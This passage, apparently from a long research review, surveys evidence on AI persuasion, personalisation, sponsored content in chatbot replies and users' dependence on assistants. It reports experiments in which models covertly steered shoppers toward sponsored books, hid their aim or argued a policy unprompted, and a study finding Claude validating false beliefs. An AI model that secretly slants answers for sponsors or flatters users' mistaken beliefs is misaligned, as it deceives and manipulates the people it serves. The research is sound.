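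A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change. A shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. These figures measure the effect of the whole conversation, and the part due to personalisation may fade faster or slower.

A contest between AI systems and human experts supports the explanation based on facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and typing speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

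### What the 81 per cent figure compares

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for personalised persuasion. In 600 short online debates, 900 people argued with either GPT-4 or another person about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the GPT-4 opponents and half of the human opponents received information about the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

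In the headline result, people who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.2 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human with no personal data. The opponents therefore differed in two ways, since GPT-4 is a machine and also had the data. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), makes the same comparison in its abstract and reports 81.7 per cent.

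Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.2 per cent rise in odds is a smaller rise in probability. If two debaters are evenly matched, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2 per cent gives odds of 1.812 to 1, a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4 per cent. Personalised GPT-4 was therefore more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time, leaving out cases where they were equally persuasive.

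GPT-4 without the facts also did somewhat better than humans, raising the odds by 21.9 per cent, though this could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives roughly 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected probability of a gap at least this large, if the facts made no difference, is about 7 per cent, and researchers usually require less than 5.

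The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of personal data on the odds now runs from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase, so the result is compatible with no benefit or with odds that more than double. The experiment is fair evidence that GPT-4 with personal data could out-argue ordinary people in a short debate, but weak evidence that the data were the reason.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) later blurred this distinction in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, where they describe the 81.2 per cent as a rise in "the probability of persuasion with personalization". They used the figure to calculate how many participants they needed, and their formula converts it into an effect of 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). The corrected figure of 48.7 per cent gives an effect of only 0.22, which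 takes more than twice as many participants to detect equally reliably.

In one experiment, 835 people read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts, tailored to each reader's profile, moved opinions no further than a neutral text did. The experiment didn't include an untailored GPT-4 text, so it can't show what the tailoring added, but it does show that a model with a reader's profile can still fail to persuade.

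Combining studies has not settled the matter either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies and found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders. Only one of the 12 results, from the GPT-4 debates, involved personalisation.

### Donations, advertisements and advice

Researchers have also tested tailoring on matters closer to what people do with an assistant. In two experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people received ten cents to keep or share among six charities. Each charity's appeal was either generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with the opposite traits. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest.

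In the first experiment, correct tailoring raised no more money than a generic appeal, and false tailoring raised less. In the second, correctly tailored appeals received 13.7 per cent of the money available, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic appeals and 11.0 per cent for falsely tailored ones. The AI's appeals were the same in both experiments, so better AI tailoring can't explain the gain in the second. The human appeals had changed, because the writers now addressed people like themselves, but the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI appeals.

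Readers also rated how persuasive each appeal was. In the second experiment, the AI's correctly tailored and generic appeals scored almost the same (4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale), while its falsely tailored appeals scored 4.55. An assistant that tailors its appeals to a wrong profile of the user may therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't tailor them at all.

Advertisements matched to personality also had mixed results. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line advertisements for an invented phone, one for people high in openness, who like new ideas and experiences, and one for people high in neuroticism, who worry easily. After seeing the openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.69 among other people. The neuroticism advertisement was no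 more effective with people high in neuroticism, whose average rating was slightly lower than everyone else's.

The openness result compares different people looking at the same advertisement, so it may arise simply because people who enjoy new things are keener on any new phone. A generic advertisement would have shown whether this was so, but the experiment did not include one. In a second study, Meguellati and colleagues used no personal data, and people preferred AI-made advertisements to human-made ones 59 per cent of the time.

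Personal references can even weaken an argument. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to judge the budget experts had recommended for flood barriers in an imaginary city. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It gave everyone the same counterarguments, but explained them to some people through their work or hobbies, beginning "Let me explain it based on your background in" and naming the field. Some people also got a warm version with praise and emojis.

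The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either the personal explanation or warmth reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. In every group, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it, so neither feature detectably changed people's decisions.

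The personal opening may have looked like a sales technique. The analogies also made each answer about 21 words longer without adding anything about flood barriers. When the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate losses from warmth and personal explanation were no longer significant.

A much smaller study used information that people didn't know they were giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before people knew about this, they rated the adapting version 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. People moved towards the model's position in 53 per cent of all conversations with adaptation and 26 per cent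 of all those without.

Once participants knew about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the researchers found no clear drop in how much opinions moved. These conversations always came second, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

The bigger problem is that the model received the bodily signals and the instruction to adapt together, so either could explain the result. It also asked fewer questions when it had both, and a more assertive style alone might persuade people better. Giving the model somebody else's heart rate, with the same instruction, would show whether tailoring to the person's own signals makes a difference.

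The results most favourable to tailoring come from simulations. In *Ψ-Bench* by Han, Du and colleagues (2026), language models tried to persuade simulated people, each played by another model from a written profile. Letting the persuader read the profile raised its score by an average of 18.24 per cent, or about nine-tenths of a point on a nine-point scale. But the simulated person was following that same profile. Real people don't match a written profile so closely, which may be why experiments with them usually find smaller gains.

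### Why the findings differ

Chance explains part of the disagreement. Each version of GPT-4 in the debate experiment had only 150 human opponents, and the headset study had 24 participants, so either study could easily overstate or understate an effect. The experiment with nearly 77,000 people gives a far more precise estimate, but only for the kind of personalisation it tested.

One possible objection is that it used only a few survey answers, which reveal little about a person compared with what an assistant could collect in a year. For selling a loan to the borrower with the credit-card debt, knowing that they once gave up on an application because of the forms is far more useful than knowing their age and how they vote. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation, found larger shifts when a model was given characteristics such as religious belief than when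 it was given only a person's previous answer. It proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a broader profile would also change real opinions more.

More data may add less than this suggests, because the model already learns something about the person from the conversation. Someone who objects that a policy costs too much has told the model which argument to answer. A profile helps only if it contains something the person would not have said anyway. This would help explain why the gains in long conversations are small, and why the earlier debates between GPT-4o and 266 people moved opinions equally far with and without personal information.

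The length of the argument may also affect how much tailoring helps. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right point for the listener may have mattered a lot. A model that can make 25 claims in nine minutes can cover most people's concerns without knowing who they are. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an experiment could vary the length limit and the personal data independently.

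Political issues are also a hard test for personalisation because the facts about a tax or a railway are the same for everybody, so a profile mainly changes how the model presents them. With personal choices, the profile can change which facts are relevant, as the borrower's divorce does. The flood-barrier experiment changed only the framing of the arguments. Yazan and colleagues mention another study in which explanations matched to people's own decision criteria made them agree with an AI's advice more often in two of three tasks.

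If that result holds more widely, the most persuasive use of a profile may also look the most like good advice. An assistant might recommend a loan to a borrower who hates forms because the loan requires no paperwork. That is a real reason to choose it, even if the assistant left out a credit union's cheaper loan to favour a paying seller.

Most experiments also involve only one conversation, whereas an assistant can return to a subject for months and people may come to trust it. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant. Their 3,160 participants used it for four weeks, and those who already had an assistant gave the new one a document that the old one had written about them. For the next eight weeks, the new assistant covertly argued with some of them about universal basic income,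 a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument about the same policy, with people who had been using the ordinary version, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Support for the government paying everyone $1,500 a month moved by 1 percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second.

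The quiet version rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. Those whose earlier chats had suggested more chances to raise it heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. People also rated this assistant as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

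These results are evidence against the idea that familiarity and repetition steadily build influence. They are weaker evidence about personalisation, because all the groups used the same platform with the same kind of background document. The instructions also allowed only one mention per relevant session. The subject, a policy that few people talk about, was unusual for an assistant and gave it few openings. Someone choosing a loan would bring up loans themselves, perhaps several times a week, so the shortage of openings would largely disappear.

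Timing might matter more than wording. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who had had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.059 for those with an opening in the previous week and 0.034 overall. The researchers chose this comparison afterwards, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others in many ways. But if the effect of a brief remark soon wears off, an assistant that is present when someone makes a purchase has an advantage over one that spoke to them a month earlier.

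### What nobody has measured yet

None of these experiments compared a persuasive assistant that had months of real memory about a person with the same assistant without that memory. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It follows people over time and includes one chatbot that uses memory and another that uses survey answers. But its instructions tell the chatbot to help people explore a topic and reach a clear outcome, not to persuade them of a fixed position. *Talk2AI* (2026) recorded 770 Italian adults over four rounds of persuasive conversations and provides data on who is easiest to influence over time.

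Experiments on personal choices have so far used small or imaginary stakes. People have given away ten cents, judged an invented city's budget and, in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), ranked shares in three unnamed drug companies before and after discussing them with an AI. With more at stake, such as a loan that takes five years to repay, people might check the advice more carefully, but they might also rely more on an assistant that seems to know them.

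The evidence is also getting old. The 77,000-person experiment used models from May 2025 or earlier, and today's models may be much better at working out which detail in a long profile matters. They are probably better at supplying facts too, so it is hard to guess whether the gap in persuasive effect between personalisation and supplying facts has narrowed.

Tailored timing remains the largest gap in the evidence. The headset study adapted the model's tone from one turn to the next, but no experiment here kept the message the same and used a person's history to choose when to send it. A fairly easy test would send half of the participants a loan offer at the hour of the day when they had made their worst past decisions, and send the other half the same offer at a random time.

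## Advertising and paid recommendations inside the conversation

Advertising gives a platform owner a reason to reach people just as they are deciding what to buy. ChatGPT has shown advertisements since February 2026. Their effect on users depends largely on whether sponsors pay to appear near the reply or to change it.

### Buying a space or buying the answer

Suppose the borrower asks which loan to take, and a lender that charges 15 per cent has paid the platform owner. The owner could show the lender's advertisement in a marked box below an honest reply. It could move the lender to the top of the list of loans but still describe every loan neutrally. Or it could instruct the model to favour the lender, so that the reply praises its simple application and warns that credit unions can be slow.

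Separate advertisements are in wide commercial use. Shopping sites such as Amazon routinely sell places at the top of their lists, but there is no public evidence that ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI sells places in the lists it writes or slants its replies towards a sponsor. What we know about the effects of slanted replies therefore comes from experiments.

OpenAI is also testing a format that comes close to a slanted reply. *Reimagining advertising with AI* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes Sponsored Agents, assistants that businesses pay for and that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement in ChatGPT. The user has chosen to talk to a seller, but the conversation looks like the ones they have with ChatGPT. The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that conversational advertising could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more effectively than anything Google or Meta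 had tried.

Researchers are already working out how to sell space inside the reply. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained to predict how likely people are to click on an advertisement in an answer. No public record of such clicks exists, so the researchers used scores based on 30 simulated personalities. Their pricing rule gives advertisers no reason to bid more or less than a click is worth to them. They add that developers could use the predictions to train a model to write advertisements, which would reward it directly for getting clicks.

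### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

ChatGPT shows advertisements below its replies to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription at $8 a month in the United States (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). In October 2026 OpenAI extended them to 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000.

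EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how advertisements are selected. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings and uses them to find advertisements that might fit. A language model trained for the purpose then interprets the conversation and proposes candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that this model tracks what the user wants over several turns. Other software removes candidates that break OpenAI's rules, repeat one another or have used up their budget. An auction then determines which advertisement appears and what it costs, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

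Advertisers can help match their ads to conversations by describing those in which their product would be relevant. They also set the most they will pay, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click. The auction is "relevance-weighted, second-price", which usually means that the software weights bids by the estimated chance of a click, as in other targeted advertising, and that the winner pays only the lowest bid that would have won.

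For example, the credit union might bid $3 with a 4 per cent chance of a click, which is worth 12 cents per showing. The expensive lender might bid $5 with a 2 per cent chance, which is worth 10 cents. The credit union wins and pays $2.50 for each click, because $2.50 at 4 per cent matches the lender's 10 cents. The weighting can help a smaller business with a more relevant offer. But it is based on the chance of a click, and a misleading promise of easy money may get more clicks than an honest interest rate.

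OpenAI decides which advertisement to show, even when the advertiser comes through another company. In The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, people familiar with the deals say that advertisers set budgets and place bids through Magnite's and PubMatic's software, while OpenAI's system keeps control over which ads appear. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI representative says the company has to do the matching itself because it doesn't share conversations with advertisers. On much of the web, by contrast, software sends information about each visitor to many potential ad buyers, who bid in real time. OpenAI's arrangement exposes less personal data, but it also gives outsiders less information about how the system chooses ads.

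### Whether memory affects the advertisements

Reports differ on whether OpenAI uses what ChatGPT remembers about a person to select advertisements. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the American test in February, listed past chats among the information used to select them. But *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 31 August that memory was not yet used and that OpenAI would ask users before personalising the advertisements.

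Both accounts can be correct, because the rule depends on where users live and on their account settings. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that personalised advertisements are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Pogorelec's article was published the day OpenAI opened advertising sales across Europe and India, so it probably describes the newer markets. The table gives the help page's rule.

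| Place and settings | What can affect the choice of advertisement |
|---|---|
| European Economic Area and Switzerland, at launch | The current chat, and general details such as location and language |
| Elsewhere, with personalised advertisements off | The current chat, and the same general details |
| Elsewhere, with personalised advertisements on but "Past chats and memory" off | All of the above, plus which advertisements the user has clicked on or hidden |
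| Elsewhere, with both settings on | All of the above, plus past chats and, if ChatGPT's memory is on, saved memories |
| Temporary chats, Plus, Pro and business plans, and accounts identified as belonging to under-18s | No advertisements |

When personalised advertisements are on, the advertising system can use ChatGPT's personalised replies in the current chat, so a memory can indirectly affect which advertisement the user sees. For example, if ChatGPT mentions a borrower's divorce from memory in a reply about loans, the system can use that reply even if the borrower has stopped it from using memories directly.

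OpenAI says it shows no advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Personal debt is not on that list, and lenders can advertise if they meet stricter conditions. A borrower could therefore see a loan offer directly below ChatGPT's advice about loans.

### What advertisers bring and what they learn

Advertisers can also supply personal data they hold. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), the news site 404 Media ran two advertisements in ChatGPT that read "ChatGPT isn’t private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats" and linked to its article about contractors who read users' conversations. 404 Media described its target audience as people asking about privacy or current technology.

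Cox reports that the same tools let advertisers upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising identifiers of Android phones. OpenAI matches the lists against its users, and the advertiser can then target the people who match. OpenAI told 404 Media that it deletes the uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list does not by itself make an advertisement appear. When asked whether it scrambles raw addresses on upload, as Meta does, the company replied only that advertisers may upload them raw or scrambled.

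OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* sets a minimum of 25,000 matched users for targeting the people on an advertiser's list. Advertisers can't see which individuals matched. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* explains that without a minimum, an advertiser could target a handful of identifiable people. Advertisers can still use smaller lists to exclude people. A shop might do this to avoid advertising to existing customers, but a lender could also do it to keep its best offer from certain people, who would never know about it.

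Advertisers can also raise their bids for people on a list. If the expensive lender doubles its $5 bid for people on its list, its offer to the borrower is worth 20 cents per showing and beats the credit union's 12 cents. It then pays $6 per click. The borrower sees a different loan because of data the lender uploaded, even though the borrower told ChatGPT nothing new and the lender never saw the conversation.

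OpenAI reports only total views and clicks to advertisers, but a click can still suggest what someone was discussing with the assistant. Advertisers may tag the links in their advertisements, so a lender could use a separate link for an advertisement aimed at conversations about debt after divorce. Anyone who arrives through that link has probably been discussing the subject, though the lender can't be sure, because its description of the conversations it wants to reach only guides where the advertisement appears. Search advertising allows the same kind of guess, but a guess based on a conversation may reveal more because people tend to tell an assistant more than they type into a search box.

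### Meta and Google

Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and advertisements on its apps. It announced the change in October 2025, to take effect on 16 December. In its example, someone who chats about hiking may later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for this purpose. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, Meta gave people who used Meta AI no separate way to opt out.

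Users will find it harder to connect Meta's advertisements to the conversations that prompted them than ChatGPT's. A ChatGPT advertisement appears below the conversation, whereas Meta's may appear on Instagram days later, among advertisements based on many other kinds of data.

Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app, Goldman reports. But it has placed advertisements in the AI-written summaries on its search pages since 2024. Its privacy policy also does not rule out using data from services such as Gmail and Photos in advertising, Sattelberg reports.

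### An experiment with real book choices

Researchers would ideally compare the three ways of promoting a product inside a commercial assistant, but only its owner can run that experiment. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built their own shop, which offered 5,495 e-books at an average price of $7.40. The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and each chose one book to receive.

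The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one version of the chat, the model put the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They added a warning and a "Sponsored" label in one of these, and in another they told the model to hide what it was doing.

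Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How the shop promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score | Change in people keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
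| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat, active persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, active persuasion with the aim hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time. When the descriptions were neutral, moving from a search page to a chat made little difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

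When the model persuaded people openly but without labels, only 22.3 per cent reported any bias, though about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Models that had to hide their aim persuaded fewer people, apparently because they toned down their usual methods.

The models often promoted sponsored books by making the others sound worse. They added reservations about the other books or described them briefly and flatly, while writing an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the models did more of this, but the researchers did not vary the methods separately, so they can't say which one caused it. The models rarely made things up. A reader who sees only the finished reply could not tell a fair criticism of the cheaper loan from one written for a sponsor.

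The experiment also tested how much people valued the book they had chosen by letting them take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created real conviction, but that seems too strong, since most people in every group preferred one dollar to a book that cost several times as much. The result shows only that people the model had persuaded valued their books about as much as everyone else did.

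After learning which books were sponsored, people could decide again. The share who kept their book fell by 5 percentage points from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The researchers couldn't deliver the books and paid people the price in cash instead, but nobody knew this while choosing.

These products were cheap, and the sponsored books were on average as good as the others because the researchers had picked them at random. People who were steered towards one therefore lost little. Someone steered towards a loan at 15 per cent interest would lose far more, but might check more carefully. The models also had no long-term profile of each shopper and could adapt only to what people said during one session, so the experiment doesn't show what months of memory would add to their persuasiveness.

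### Personalised advertisements in the reply and the value of labels

An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), did tailor its advertisements to the person. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that either showed no advertisements, worked unlabelled personalised product advertisements into its replies, or did the same with a label. People struggled to notice the advertisements and rated replies containing unlabelled ones higher. Once they learned about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative, intrusive and less trustworthy. Tang and Shin add in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) that many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions.

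The study tested personalised advertisements as a whole, so it can't show whether the personal details made them more effective. People's reports are also a weak measure of influence, because people may be wrong about why they preferred a product. The ratings are more worrying, because a company that trained its assistant on them would reward advertisements that users don't notice.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in *LLMAdBench* when they changed only the position of an advertisement. In 258 conversations, they placed the same short advertisement before, early in, late in or after the reply, with and without a label. People then made 18,576 judgements comparing the versions. Positions that made the advertisement easier to notice tended to be less popular, and labelling it shifted people's preference towards the end of the reply.

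A company can't rely on AI raters for this kind of testing. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions, even the most consistent of eight leading models reversed about a quarter of its decisions.

The book experiment leaves the effect of labels on choices uncertain. People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with a label and a warning than without them, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The published margins of error are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, so they may have differed in other ways. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book.

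The label showed people which books were sponsored, but not that the model was making the others sound worse. Sometimes the model even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. This problem affects labels on slanted replies much more than labels on separate advertisements. A label on a box below ChatGPT's answer shows the reader which part is paid for, as long as OpenAI keeps the answer free of the sponsor's influence.

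### The case for advertising

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't or won't pay. Free users can also switch off the advertisements without buying a subscription, but they then get fewer messages and features.

Advertising doesn't yet pay for much of this. In August 2026, OpenAI was earning $1 billion a year from it, or less than a dollar per weekly user. Many of those users were not yet seeing advertisements, so the figure will probably rise even if the format stays the same. Advertisers may also want more prominent formats. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that some agencies had complained of seeing no results from ChatGPT.

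Advertisements can also be useful. The borrower may learn from one that a local credit union exists. OpenAI argues that conversations give it a better idea of what people need than other advertising systems have. That is plausible, but OpenAI has published no evidence that people who see the advertisements make better purchases.

The owner also has a reason to protect trust, because users who suspect that advertisers can pay to influence the answers may leave. OpenAI says that it runs advertising on separate systems, that ChatGPT can't see the advertisements by default, and that it doesn't optimise for time spent. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users dismissed few advertisements. It gave no figures, and people may leave an advertisement alone because they have learned to ignore it. Still, OpenAI's report covers real users, unlike the experiments.

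The book experiment gives some evidence that losing users' trust would harm the owner. After learning about the sponsorship, people who had used a chat were less likely to keep their book, while those who had used the search page hardly changed their minds. But the risk of losing trust gives the owner a reason to avoid only the influence users are likely to discover, and the average detection score was below 10 per cent when the model hid its aim.

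OpenAI runs advertisements and answers on separate systems, which prevents an advertiser from editing a particular answer. But the company could still change how it trains the answering model, for example to reward replies that keep people comparing products for longer. Outsiders who compared accounts with and without advertisements would miss such a change if both accounts used the same model. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues for regular independent audits.

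## Dependence, delegated judgement and attachment

Even an assistant that takes no money from sponsors can weaken its user's autonomy if the user comes to depend on it. Dependence can mean losing a skill because the assistant now does the work, handing over value judgements to it, or becoming emotionally attached to it. These can occur together, but each affects autonomy differently, and none always reduces it.

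### When dependence reduces autonomy

Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may get worse at reading maps, but they still choose where to go and are more likely to arrive. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines domain-specific autonomy as the capacity to govern one's own actions in a particular area of skill or expertise. A programmer who relies on an assistant might lose some of this capacity when writing code unaided, but still be better able to build what they want.

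Losing a skill does more damage if people need it to judge the assistant's work. A borrower who forgets the formula for monthly payments can use a calculator, but one who no longer knows what makes a loan expensive can't tell when the assistant recommends a bad one. The borrower may also repay the loan for five years without learning that a cheaper one existed, whereas a driver soon finds out if a navigation app gave wrong directions.

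Value judgements are different because the answer depends partly on what the person cares about. When someone is deciding whether to ring their sister after a quarrel, an assistant may help by pointing out how often they mention missing her. But if they simply accept its verdict, they are acting on values that came from the model's post-training. People can let others guide them on moral questions and remain autonomous, as long as they have thought about whose guidance to follow and would still choose it.

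Emotional attachment to an assistant can be harmless, but Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, list the exploitation of emotional dependence among the main risks of relationships with assistants. They describe attachment ranging from something like a child's fondness for a toy to a bond so strong that the person can hardly bear to leave. They argue that people at the far end are less able to make free and informed decisions, because someone could use their feelings to manipulate or coerce them. People can also exploit one another's feelings, but a user's anger or disappointment gives them no hold over an assistant, because it has no feelings to appeal to.

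### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Their study, *Who's in Charge?*, was led from Anthropic, Claude's developer. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

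Transcripts seldom show what people value or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will disempower the user. They compare this to a patient's reliance on a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. Most doctors don't act badly, but the patient could lose a great deal if theirs did.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three measures. It also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

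| Measure | What could happen to the user | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | They come to believe something false | Claude confirms that relatives and intelligence agencies are plotting against them | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | They adopt the assistant's moral verdicts as their own | They trust only the assistant's ethical guidance | None found |
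| Action distortion | They act in ways that don't express their values | They leave many decisions, in different parts of life, to the assistant | 0.018% |

Reality distortion potential reached the severe level most often, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The other two measures reached the severe level in more than one conversation in 10,000.

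The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, compared with roughly 5 per cent of those about health and under 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, which helps keep the overall rate low.

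In many of the worrying relationship conversations, Claude told users that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote their romantic messages word for word, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Users had usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves. The potential for reality distortion came more often from Claude validating what users already believed than from false information, which it seldom invented.

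These figures are rough. The grading model's ratings were within one level of human graders' ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation the model rated severe could be one that a person would rate moderate. The count of actual harm is probably too low, because few people return to the same conversation to report that the advice went wrong. A person who asks for a finished break-up message may also know exactly what they want to say, in which case the potential harm does not occur.

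The study can't show what personalisation contributed, because Sharma and colleagues assessed each conversation separately and did not compare users who had memory on with those who had it off. They suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values might even reduce the risk, which could be right if those values are stable and correctly recorded.

### The rise during 2025 and the approval ratings

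Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before that, but the increase was spread over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

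People were also discussing personal subjects more often, but this can't fully explain the rise either, because the rate went up within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For example, if better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the sample. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

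Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three measures. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief also gave higher ratings than average, and most of them still held the belief at the end of the conversation. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. So a company can learn from approval ratings about harm that users notice, but harm that users don't notice may raise those ratings.

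Some companies' training may not encourage such replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 requests designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. Training on the reward model's scores would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have fixed it.

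### Writing with personalised suggestions

Experiments can compare personalised and ordinary help directly, although the two most relevant ones did not use long-term memory. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people each read two newspaper articles with opposing views and then wrote an essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. For 24 of them, the suggestions drew only on passages they had highlighted while reading, and for the other 22, on the full articles.

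| | Suggestions from the full articles | Suggestions from the writer's highlights |
|---|---|---|
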